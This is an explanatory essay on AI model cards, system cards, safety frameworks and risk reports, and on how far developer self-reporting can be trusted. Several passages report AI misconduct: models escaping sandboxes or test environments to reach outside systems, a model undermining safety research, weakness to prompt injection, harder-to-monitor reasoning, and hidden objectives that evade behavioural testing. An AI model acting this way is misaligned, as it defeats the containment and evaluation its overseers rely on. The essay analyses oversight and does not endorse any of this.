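# Model cards and safety frameworks as evidence of what AI developers disclose: the limits set by self-reporting, redaction and uneven practice

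## What model cards, system cards and safety frameworks are

Model cards, system cards and safety frameworks are documents in which AI developers describe their own models and policies. A developer publishes a model card or system card for a particular model, describing what the model can do, how the developer tested it and what safeguards it has. A safety framework is a standing policy in which the developer names the severe risks it will test for and states what it will do if a model reaches a set level of danger. A newer type of document, the risk report, appeared in 2025 and 2026. In it, a developer makes a case for how much risk its models pose, including models that only its own staff use.

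The developer writes all of these documents. Researchers, journalists and regulators read them because outsiders seldom have any other detailed account of how a company tested a leading model. Laws in California and the European Union now rely on some of them.

### Model cards and system cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed model cards because machine learning models already used in hiring, medicine and policing came with very little documentation, while electronic components came with datasheets. Eight of the paper's nine authors worked at Google. One motivating case was the experience of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, who found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women, which a single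 accuracy figure for the whole population would have hidden.

To address this, they proposed a record of one to two pages to accompany each released model. It had nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions that may affect performance), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Its central part was separate test results for each group of people and for combinations of groups, such as age together with race. They intended the card for readers ranging from engineers choosing between models to policymakers and people affected by a model's decisions, who might use it to seek a remedy.

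Mitchell and colleagues also let developers leave things out when they first proposed model cards. They accepted that a company might be unable to describe its training data, and they wrote that the section on model details should not force anyone to "reveal proprietary training techniques". Developers could also tailor the list of sections to the model. Google's *Introducing the Model Card Toolkit for Easier Model Transparency Reporting* (2020) later offered developers a standard template to make the cards easier to produce.

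A system card covers more than a single model. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to an engine, which needs a chassis, wheels and steering to move a car. Users interact with a product that adds filters, instructions, tools and monitoring to the model, and any of these can create or remove a risk. The paper credits Meta with formalizing the idea, and Meta later published 22 system cards for general readers on topics such as how Facebook and Instagram rank posts. Companies have since used the names loosely. OpenAI and Anthropic publish a "system card" with each major model, Google mostly keeps "model card", and Microsoft calls its nearest equivalent a "Transparency Note".

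The documents have also grown enormously. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, runs to more than 200 pages. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone, with safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity, and offers Mythos, with looser safeguards, to organizations it has vetted. The card covers seven areas:

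- catastrophic risks, under Anthropic's own safety framework
- cybersecurity
- responses to harmful requests
- the safety of the model when it acts as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools
- alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends
- the welfare of the model itself
- general capabilities

A reader of the 2018 proposal would recognize little of this. The tests for bias and those on elections together take up seven pages. The account of the training data takes up less than one, and describes a "proprietary mix" of public internet text, other datasets and material generated by other models. But the card also contains far more than a two-page form could hold, some of it unflattering. For instance, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors, and that during an outside partner's test the model exploited a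 flaw in its sandbox (the sealed environment meant to contain it) to read files outside.

A card normally comes out at or near a model's release, but its text can change afterwards. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and two days later added a changelog of corrections, including to figures labeled with the wrong model's name. OpenAI sometimes extends an old card instead of writing a new one, as it did for GPT-6.1 Terra in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Anyone who cites a card should therefore note its date as well as its title.

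Fewer people read the cards as they have grown longer. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, puts the length of the Fable 5 card at 319 pages, and the reviewer admits to skipping various things. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) went through the card for Anthropic's next flagship within two days of its release, and explained that he has done so many that he now concentrates on what is new. Many other people probably know these cards only through such summaries or the developer's own executive summary.

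### Safety frameworks

A card describes an existing model, whereas safety frameworks arose from the worry that a future model might acquire a dangerous ability before its developer had decided what to do about it. METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the concept in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September of that year, and OpenAI followed within months with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework.

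In its basic form, a safety framework sets out the steps a developer will take if a model can do a certain thing. The condition is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers further tests or safeguards. Anthropic, for example, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could stand in for the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had passed CB-1 but not reached CB-2.

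A developer can still release a model that has crossed a capability threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, explains that the developer then applies safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. That judgment covers the model and its safeguards together, and is much harder to pin down than whether the model has crossed the threshold. METR notes that there is no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable. The frameworks the Forum quotes are similarly vague. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon asks whether they "appropriately mitigate" it.

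Frameworks also cover far fewer topics than cards do. The Forum says a risk belongs in a framework only if the model adds something that existing tools do not, the harm would be severe and large in scale, there is a credible path to it, and it would be quick or irreversible once it started. In practice, frameworks have focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that act autonomously in harmful ways or speed up AI research. Most therefore contain little on matters such as bias, though METR found exceptions. Nvidia's framework included unlawful discrimination, and Cohere's concentrated on risks to its business customers.

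Whether a tester finds that a model has crossed a threshold depends on how hard the tester tries to draw out its full ability. The prompts, tools and settings used to do this are called elicitation. Suppose a model can explain how to grow a pathogen but has been trained to refuse questions on the subject. A tester who only asks directly will record a low score, while someone who later gets around the refusals will get a very different result. Developers therefore often test a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the safeguards. Smaller choices can matter too. In one correction to the Fable 5 card, Anthropic said that the model had performed best in a business simulation at "high effort", not at "max effort" as first stated. A tester who tried only the top setting, which uses more computing, would have missed the model's best result.

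When testing shows that a model is near or past a threshold, a typical framework calls for protecting the model's weights and restricting what users can get the model to do. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who steals them can run it without the developer's safeguards. Many frameworks also commit the company to halting deployment, or even development, if it cannot put adequate measures in place.

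Governments encouraged such frameworks at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish them. Four more companies joined later. By March 2025 METR had counted twelve developers with published policies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It checked each policy for nine common elements. Nine of the twelve policies set capability thresholds, eight gave conditions for halting deployment, and seven stated an intention to elicit a model's full abilities. Only a provision for updating the policy appeared in all twelve.

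Companies have continued to publish frameworks since then. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that twelve companies published or updated frameworks during 2025 (a separate count from the earlier one, which was also twelve). They say that most such risk management is still voluntary, but that a few jurisdictions are starting to write parts of it into law.

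A safety framework can shape a system card, as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does in the company's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17. The framework's ratings include High and Critical, and the card groups evaluations by the level they help to assess, with separate sections for biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. The card covers two models, Astra and Sol. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, but only Astra reached High for self-improvement. Readers need the framework to interpret these ratings, because only the framework defines the levels and the safeguards each one requires.

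### Risk reports

Each system card covers one model, but a company may run several models at once, some of them only internally. A risk report is a periodic publication in which a developer argues for a conclusion about how much risk its models pose and gives the evidence and assumptions behind it. It suits readers who can test that argument, such as outside evaluators, safety researchers and regulators.

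Anthropic uses its cards and risk reports together. One section of its card for Mythos 5.1 covers how the new model changes the analysis in the most recent risk report, from August 2026. Another section updates the argument about alignment. There Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. The full argument is in the risk report.

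OpenAI addresses internal use in its system cards, though sometimes briefly. The internal deployment section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which predates the GPT-6.2 card, fits on a single page.

### Disclosed positioning

Disclosed positioning is what a developer publicly says about its AI's abilities, risks and safeguards, and the commitments that apply to it. Cards, frameworks and risk reports contain much of this, but so do launch announcements, where the same kinds of statement help to sell a product. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, includes a claim that the models solved two open problems in black hole physics on the same page as the safeguards and the price per million tokens.

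OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, an announcement published on September 1, 2026, shortly before the release of GPT-6 Astra, contains every kind of statement. OpenAI described the model's ability, saying that with suitable tools and access, Astra could discover previously unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, with no human directing it from one stage to the next. In its risk rating, OpenAI judged that this ability met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first time it had placed a model at that level. It also described safeguards, including training the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably and monitoring that could stop activity that looked unauthorized. Finally, it committed to giving more details of its testing in the system card at launch.

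Some of these statements are easier to check than others. An outsider with access to the model can test an ability, at least in part. The rating is OpenAI's own judgment against a threshold that OpenAI set. Someone would need to see inside the company's systems to confirm that the monitoring works as described. The commitment was the easiest to verify, because the system card is dated September 3, two days later, and includes evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, an outside testing group.

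Three limits affect how much a reader can learn from any of these documents. The first is self-reporting. The developer usually runs the tests, interprets the results and writes the document. Anthropic, for example, states that it ran most of the Fable 5.1 evaluations in-house. The second is redaction, the removal of content before publication. Anthropic marks its August 2026 risk report as redacted in the file name. The third is uneven practice. Developers follow no common format, so a test or threshold missing from one company's document may reflect a difference in reporting as easily as a difference in the model.

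## What a published document can be evidence of

How much these limits matter depends on what a reader wants to find out. Suppose a developer writes in a system card that its new model poses a low risk of catastrophe. A journalist may only need to establish what the company told the public, and the card is close to the best possible evidence of that. A regulator may want to know whether the company's staff believe the statement and carried out the tests they describe. The card is less helpful for this because it is the company's account of itself. A hospital deciding whether to let the model run its computer network wants to know whether the risk is in fact low, and the company could be sincere about that and still be wrong.

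### What the developer says, what it does and what is true

Even a company's public position can be hard to identify, because some companies publish more than one framework. OpenAI (2026) publishes a Frontier Governance Framework, written around legal requirements, alongside its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic has both a Responsible Scaling Policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. For Anthropic, they scored the Responsible Scaling Policy because they considered it the more comprehensive of the two. Scoring the Frontier Compliance Framework instead might have produced a different result.

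The text of a single document can also change. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the public versions of the same twelve companies' frameworks and found nine files that a company had replaced with changed text at the same web address or under the same version label. Two readers could therefore cite the same version of a framework but quote different text. OpenAI avoids some of this confusion by including a dated change log in its system card for GPT-6 Astra. The entry for September 22, 2026 records that OpenAI had updated some of the alignment evaluations and added Astra's results on the new versions.

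A company's conduct is harder to infer from what it publishes. Stelling and colleagues took the frameworks at face value, so they warn that their scores may underrate a company that does careful work but writes little about it, and overrate one that makes detailed promises but neglects them. They say outsiders cannot tell these companies apart without independent auditing. Old descriptions of good practice don't help much either. In 2022, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, in which testers attack a model without a fixed list of harms to look for. Stelling and colleagues point out that this might have been a discontinued experiment, so they were unsure whether a company should get credit for such a practice if its current framework does not mention it. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi read eight release documents and frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google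 DeepMind and Meta, and notes that the evidence most important to a decision can stay inside a company even as it publishes more documents.

The developer itself may not know the truth about its model. In the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, on its assessment of the model under its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind calls its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data. More data would not solve every problem of this kind. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that testing a model's behavior can show that it has an ability but not that it lacks a hidden objective. A model that conceals an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one.

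Seth and Sankarapu's argument is narrower than their title may suggest, since they accept behavioral tests as sufficient for questions such as whether a model is biased. They also cite experiments in which simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Under current laws, independent evaluators do not get the access those experiments required, and Seth and Sankarapu do not think such methods are mature enough to settle the matter alone. A developer that writes "we found no sign of hidden objectives" may therefore be reporting its tests accurately and still have shown very little about the model.

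### Results, judgments, commitments and admissions

That sentence about hidden objectives reports a result, which is the easiest kind of statement to prove false. If a developer writes that a model solved 40% of a set of tasks, the statement is false if the test, run as described, gave a different figure. Anthropic's corrections to the Fable 5 card show that such mistakes happen. A correct figure can still mislead if the tester did a poor job of drawing out the model's abilities.

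"The risk is low" is a judgment, as is OpenAI's statement that it "now believe[s]" Astra meets its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Judgments can change with the evidence, as Anthropic's did when it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from "very low" to "low", but revising a judgment does not make the earlier one a lie. American securities law offers a useful account of when a judgment is false. In *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of a pharmacy company that had told investors it believed its contracts were lawful. The federal government later sued the company, alleging that it took kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought its stock also sued.

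Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Court, held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. She imagined a chief executive who says that her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market. The claim is false if a competitor has just introduced a sharper television, even if the executive doesn't know about it. But if the executive says "I believe" her company's televisions have the highest resolution, and does believe it, her statement is still true.

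But the Court held that a statement of opinion can still be false or misleading. It is false if the speaker does not hold the opinion. It can also contain a false fact, for instance if the chief executive adds that her televisions use a patented technology and they do not. And it can mislead if the company leaves out facts about its inquiry or knowledge that conflict with what a reasonable reader would take from the statement. The Court added that a company need not mention every fact that weighs against its opinion, because reasonable investors do not expect all the evidence to agree.

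The Court was interpreting a law on share offerings, and a court might treat a system card differently, but the distinctions still carry over well. "We believe the risk is low" would be false if the people responsible for it privately thought the risk was high, or if they supported it with a test nobody ran. It would be misleading if readers would naturally assume an investigation that never took place. It would not be false just because the model later caused a disaster. A stated judgment is therefore better evidence of what a company believes than of how dangerous its model is.

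It also helps if the company has defined its terms, because it is hard to imagine an event that would prove a rating of "low" risk wrong if nobody has said what "low" means. Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached.

A commitment concerns what a company will do, so when the company makes it, only the implied claim that it intends to keep the commitment can be false. The company may later break it. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework committed it to share evaluation results. Other commitments are so loosely worded that a company could hardly break them. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for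 major steps, including a pause in development.

Finally, a result or judgment may also be an admission, meaning a statement that the company had a commercial reason not to make. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026) highlights one from OpenAI's system card for Astra, which reports that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor for signs of misalignment. This could be false, but OpenAI had little reason to invent it.

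Some apparent admissions also help to sell the product. The first point in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra is that the model meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. This is a warning, but it also advertises the model to companies that want to find flaws in their own systems.

### How far a statement should move a reader

The likelihood ratio gives a way to compare these statements. It is the probability that a developer would make a statement if some hypothesis were true, divided by the probability that it would make the same statement if the hypothesis were false. Write H for the hypothesis and S for the statement. A reader starts with some odds on H and multiplies them by the ratio:

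$$\frac{P(H \mid S)}{P(\text{not } H \mid S)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(S \mid H)}{P(S \mid \text{not } H)}$$

If Seth and Sankarapu are right that a model hiding an objective would produce the same test record as a model without a hidden objective, the record has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives readers no reason to change their estimate of whether the model is hiding one.

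As an invented example of a reassuring judgment, suppose that 10% of models are high-risk, and that developers write "low" in the cards of 95% of low-risk models and 60% of high-risk ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are high-risk and 60 of those are rated "low", as are 855 of the 900 low-risk models. That makes 915 cards that say "low", 60 of them for high-risk models. The likelihood ratio is 0.60 divided by 0.95, or about 0.63, so seeing "low" reduces a reader's estimate of the chance that the model is high-risk only from 10% to about 6.6%.

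The reader learns little from a rating of "low" because the developer would probably have written it even if the model were high-risk. If developers wrote it for only 10% of high-risk models, it would lower the estimated chance that the model is high-risk to about 1.2%. The value of any reassuring sentence as evidence therefore depends on how likely the company would have been to write it about a dangerous model.

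In the second example, also invented, 10% of models have a certain fault. Companies admit the fault 40% of the time when it exists and 1% of the time when it does not, perhaps because a test wrongly detected it. Out of 1,000 models, 40 of the 100 with the fault come with an admission, and so do 9 of the 900 without it. The likelihood ratio is 40, and a reader who sees an admission should raise the estimated probability of the fault from 10% to about 82%.

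The companies in this example hide most of their faults, but the admission is still persuasive. A reader can believe a company that reports something bad about itself without thinking it candid, provided that false admissions are rare. They may be more common when the danger makes the product sound impressive. If companies announced a non-existent danger 20% of the time for that reason, the same admission would raise the estimate to only about 18%.

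Nobody has measured these rates for AI developers, but the strength of a statement as evidence still depends on how they compare. A reader who asks only whether a company is trustworthy will therefore tend to give too much weight to its reassurances and too little to its admissions.

### The tobacco and energy cases

In some industries, historians can compare what companies said with what they knew. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, describes two such cases.

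Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer emerged in the 1950s. A 1954 study by the American Cancer Society found that smokers had a 52% higher death rate. Tobacco manufacturers, one of whose executives stated "Doubt is our product", paid that year for public statements that stressed uncertainty while privately funding research that confirmed the danger.

The energy case began with a 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute, an industry body, that linked rising carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and listed melting ice caps among the possible consequences. Researchers at ExxonMobil later modeled the course of global warming with 63 to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly treated such projections as speculative. In 1980 the Institute published a booklet that played down climate risks, six months after the Stanford engineer John Laurmann had told its own task force that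 climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt".

These public statements are still excellent evidence of what the companies told people, but they were misleading evidence of what the companies knew. Most were judgments about how uncertain the science was. By the Supreme Court's reasoning, such a judgment is false if the speaker does not hold it, and it may mislead if the speaker leaves out its own research that flatly contradicts it. A reader could not have shown either without seeing the internal documents, and in the tobacco case it took decades of litigation to bring the companies' evidence out. The statements also had a poor likelihood ratio, because a company that stresses doubt whether or not its product is harmful gives readers almost no information by doing so.

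Like these companies, AI developers have products to sell and, according to Bommasani and colleagues, hold the fullest information about their models' abilities and risks. This combination is reason enough to want independent checks, whatever anyone thinks of the people involved.

The comparison should not go much further. Bommasani and colleagues say they are not suggesting that AI companies share the motives of oil and tobacco companies, or that AI will follow the same course. They note that many AI companies have published safety frameworks, but that it remains to be seen whether conduct will match them. OpenAI's admission that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor has no counterpart in the two histories they recount. They also chose those histories for their lessons about policy, such as the need for transparency and outside checks, not as a sample of how companies usually behave. The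 histories prove that an industry can mislead the public for decades, but they can't be used to estimate how often companies do so, or what number should replace the 60% in the invented example.

Another difference is that the tobacco and energy companies had research that gave fairly clear answers, whereas an AI developer may have no clear answer to hide. If its reassurance proves false, the cause may be a weak test rather than a concealed one. Internal documents would then show what its staff believed, but not whether they were right.

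In another way, readers of AI documents are worse off, because outsiders can't study a model used only inside an AI company unless the company gives them access. Scientists could study smokers and the atmosphere without help from the industries concerned.

### Seeing, knowing and holding to account

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that transparency is necessary but not enough. Ananny and Crawford (2018) raise a more basic objection in *Seeing without knowing*. They argue that people who call for transparency tend to assume that seeing a system leads to understanding it, and that understanding it gives them the power to govern it. They set out ten ways this can fail.

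Several limits of transparency apply to system cards. A company can release so much material that readers miss what matters, either by accident or as a deliberate tactic, and a 319-page card carries that risk even if the company means well. A card also describes a system at one point in time, and later changes can make the description out of date. Even full access may not bring understanding. Ananny and Crawford mention image recognition systems that failed on people with dark skin, where the engineers could see everything and still could not say precisely where the problem arose. Disclosure may also change nothing if the company can endure bad publicity and nobody is in a position to act on what is revealed.

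Public statements may still be worth having, because others can hold a company to them. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and was late with the safety report. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that the lawmakers wrote to the company and called the delay a "failure to honour" its commitment at the Seoul summit. A spokesperson replied that Google DeepMind was fulfilling its public commitments, including that one. The lawmakers had learned little about how Gemini worked, but they could point to a written promise, and the company had to answer them.

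A published statement can carry more weight as evidence when the law penalizes false ones. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of the 2025 law SB 53, forbids developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also forbids large developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their own frameworks. Under section 22757.15, a large developer that breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

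Such penalties could make the statements better evidence. In the invented example, if fear of a lawsuit led developers to write "low" for only 20% of high-risk models instead of 60%, a reader who saw the word could put the probability that the model is high-risk at about 2.3% instead of 6.6%. But California exempts statements that developers made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. The law therefore deters lies and carelessness, but it doesn't penalize a developer that tested its model sensibly and got the wrong answer.

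Holding a company to its words also requires someone who can notice when it departs from them. The central conclusion of *Transparent to whom?*, an article on the accountability of algorithms, is that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience. Zhu adds that a standard cannot bind a company that can revise it unnoticed. In California, that audience may have little evidence to work with. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law includes no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General.

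In a LessWrong discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one commenter argues that the ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid the subject of catastrophic risk altogether, for example in interviews and posts. The law partly guards against this by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. But it does not require their executives to discuss the subject anywhere else, and an executive's unguarded remark may reveal more than a summary that lawyers have approved.

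## Self-reporting: the developer as tester, judge and author

A system card can mislead readers without containing a false sentence, so a ban on false statements deals with only part of the problem. A developer that tests its own model can favor it, deliberately or not, at any stage from choosing the tests to writing the summary.

### Falsehood, bias and honest ignorance

A falsehood here means a statement that the company's own records contradict, whether it was a lie or a mistake. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, attributed a quotation to that model that had come from Claude Opus 4.6, an error that anyone with the transcripts could have caught. Anthropic removed the quotation the next day.

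A report can be biased even if every statement in it is accurate. If a company scores its model in ten ways and publishes only the most flattering result, the figure is correct, but readers cannot tell it was selected unless they see the other nine. The bias can also be unintentional. Engineers often look for a bug in the test after a disappointing score but have less reason to look after a good one, so errors that raise the score are more likely to remain than errors that lower it.

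A company can also be honestly mistaken. It believes what it writes and has not slanted it, but its internal documents contain the same mistake, so someone has to look beyond those documents to find it.

The statement "We found no misuse" is false if staff did find some, biased if they searched only where they expected to find none, and made in ignorance if the system never recorded the relevant conversations. A reader who has only the model card usually can't tell which of these problems, if any, applies.

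### Choosing the tests and the settings

A developer must first decide which dangers to look for. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's August 2026 report defines its main misalignment scenario as deliberate harm by a model, which leaves out sloppy code and honest mistakes. He contrasts this with a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In his view, much of the damage was incidental to what the models were trying to do. A report could correctly find a low risk of deliberate harm without covering accidents like that.

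Every report has to leave something out, and this one is already 186 pages long. Anthropic also states its definitions openly, which is why Mowshowitz can argue with them, and it would be harder to criticize a company that never mentioned what it had left out.

The developer also chooses how to run each test. Companies want high scores on coding tests and low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, so they have more reason to spend weeks improving the prompts and tools for the coding tests. In its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic generally took the scores of other companies' models from those companies' own publications or from public leaderboards. This avoids the suspicion that it ran a competitor's model badly, but neighboring columns in a table can then come from different set-ups, each chosen by a company that wanted its own model to do well.

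Settings affect safety scores too. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better with the standing safety instructions that accompany every conversation on claude.ai, the company's chat service, than without them. It published both sets of results. The claude.ai results alone would have accurately described what users of that service encounter, but would have been too favorable for a business that builds a product on the model without such instructions.

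### Keeping the best result

The effect of choosing among results is easy to calculate. Suppose a company trains ten variants of a model and gives each a test of 600 questions. All ten are equally good, and each would get 60% right over an endless supply of similar questions. On any particular 600, luck moves the score up or down. The standard error, which measures the typical size of that movement, is

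$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{600}} = 0.02$$

or 2 percentage points. If the company publishes the score of a variant it picked at random, the figure will be right on average. If it publishes the highest of *n* scores, the expected gain from luck alone is

$$\sigma \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, n \, \varphi(x) \, \Phi(x)^{n-1} \, dx$$

where σ is the standard error, and φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. With ten variants the integral comes to about 1.54, so the expected gain is about 3.1 points. The company would typically announce a score of 63% for a model that deserves 60%.

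| Equally good variants tested | Expected gain from publishing only the best, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 3.1 |
| 27 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 5.0 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few variants. The calculation assumes that each variant's luck is independent, which exaggerates the effect if all ten answer the same 600 questions. An easy set of questions would then raise all ten scores, and picking the highest would not add to that shared increase. If half of the variance is common to all ten, the gain drops to about 2.2 points. Real variants also differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead will usually reflect a real difference. The company could find out how much by testing the winner on new questions.

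On a test of dangerous knowledge, the company would prefer a low score, and it is more likely to get one if it runs the test several times and reports the lowest result. If the threshold is 50%, the model's true score is 52% and the standard error is 2 points, a single run will wrongly put the model below the threshold about 16% of the time. With ten independent runs, the lowest score will fall below the threshold about 82% of the time.

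A well-known example comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues, several of whom worked at the AI company Cohere, reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that a few large companies could test many variants there privately and publish only the score they liked. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the period before it released Llama 4. They also entered two identical copies of one model, which ended up 17 points apart on the leaderboard's scale, so a company that tested many variants and published only the best score could benefit from chance.

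That was in the spring of 2025, and Chatbot Arena has since lost some of its importance as evidence in these documents. The capabilities chapter of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card has headings for more than thirty tests, and Chatbot Arena is not one of them. The problem remains, however, because tests that a company runs on its own computers leave no public record, whereas Singh and colleagues could count Meta's variants because the models appeared on a public site. Anthropic states that its figures come from the final versions of the model unless it says otherwise. That rules out quoting an early version that happened to do well on one test, but readers still have to take the number of attempts on trust.

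### Drawing the line

A developer that tests its own model also decides what the scores mean. In one test for the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic had a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards run influence campaigns, and the model scored in the range the company associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive, explaining that the test seemed too easy to distinguish between strong models and that the campaigns targeted simulated people.

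Both objections are sensible, but Anthropic must have known before it ran the test that the targets were simulated, and simulated people could just as well be harder to manipulate than real ones. If the company would have accepted a low score as reassuring without raising the same objections, then no score could have counted against the model. A company can protect itself against this suspicion by writing down in advance which results would count as crossing the threshold.

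The developer also sets the threshold, often with some idea of how its models will score. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic changed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons from AI that could "significantly help" threat actors to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In the same report, Anthropic says that its models may significantly help the relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. Mowshowitz thinks it is reasonable to put the substitution of experts first, but worries about looking only at that scenario. The new wording may well be better, but a reader who sees only "below the threshold" would not learn that the models might have crossed the old one.

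### Writing the summary

A company can also strongly influence readers through the wording of its summary alone. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Centre for AI Security and Safety at the Norwegian institute Simula, gives an example. The researchers compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but did not test the models.

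Simula's strongest complaint is about regressions, or ways in which Mythos 5 was less safe than earlier models. The card includes testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research, for example by working against attempts to evaluate it. Mythos 5 was also worse at resisting prompt injection (hidden instructions in a web page or file that hijack the model) and at handling self-harm. Anthropic disclosed all of this, but Simula thinks the company gave it little prominence beneath a reassuring headline, and calls this the clearest sign that Anthropic presented the model as better than the evidence showed.

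Simula's article gives the ratio, "seven times", without the two rates. A rise from 0.1% to 0.7% would mean something very different from a rise from 10% to 70%. Leaving out the rates makes the change look more dramatic, just as a soothing headline makes it look less so. Simula's point about emphasis still holds, because someone who read only the headline would not have known there was a regression.

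Simula does not treat this as unique to Anthropic. It found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, and it rates Anthropic's disclosures about rival models and contamination above those of OpenAI and Google. Contamination occurs when a model has seen test questions during training. But Simula criticizes Anthropic for no longer disclosing some details of contamination, and for a background safeguard that reduced the model's performance on certain advanced tasks without notice to users. Anthropic later changed that safeguard. According to the card's changelog, it now passes the request to an Opus model instead and is the same kind of safeguard as the others.

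The summary of the next card, for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, is less open to Simula's complaint. In it, Anthropic calls the results on harmful requests "mixed" and says that the model gave undesirable responses to single-message harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behavior but better than Mythos 5. If it had reported only the improvement over Mythos 5, the summary would still have been accurate, but readers would not have learned that the model did worse than Opus 5.

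Outsiders can rarely compare a developer's summary with the internal evidence. For its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic asked one of its own models to make that comparison. According to The Next Web, the company gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft section on misalignment misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. In a 24-minute review, the model noted its own conflict of interest and judged the section candid and largely faithful, but wrote that one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said they would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time, but published the report with the review included.

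A 24-minute review by the company's own product is a poor substitute for an independent review. The product's criticism of the company, like the company's other admissions, is stronger evidence than its praise.

### What outsiders can reproduce

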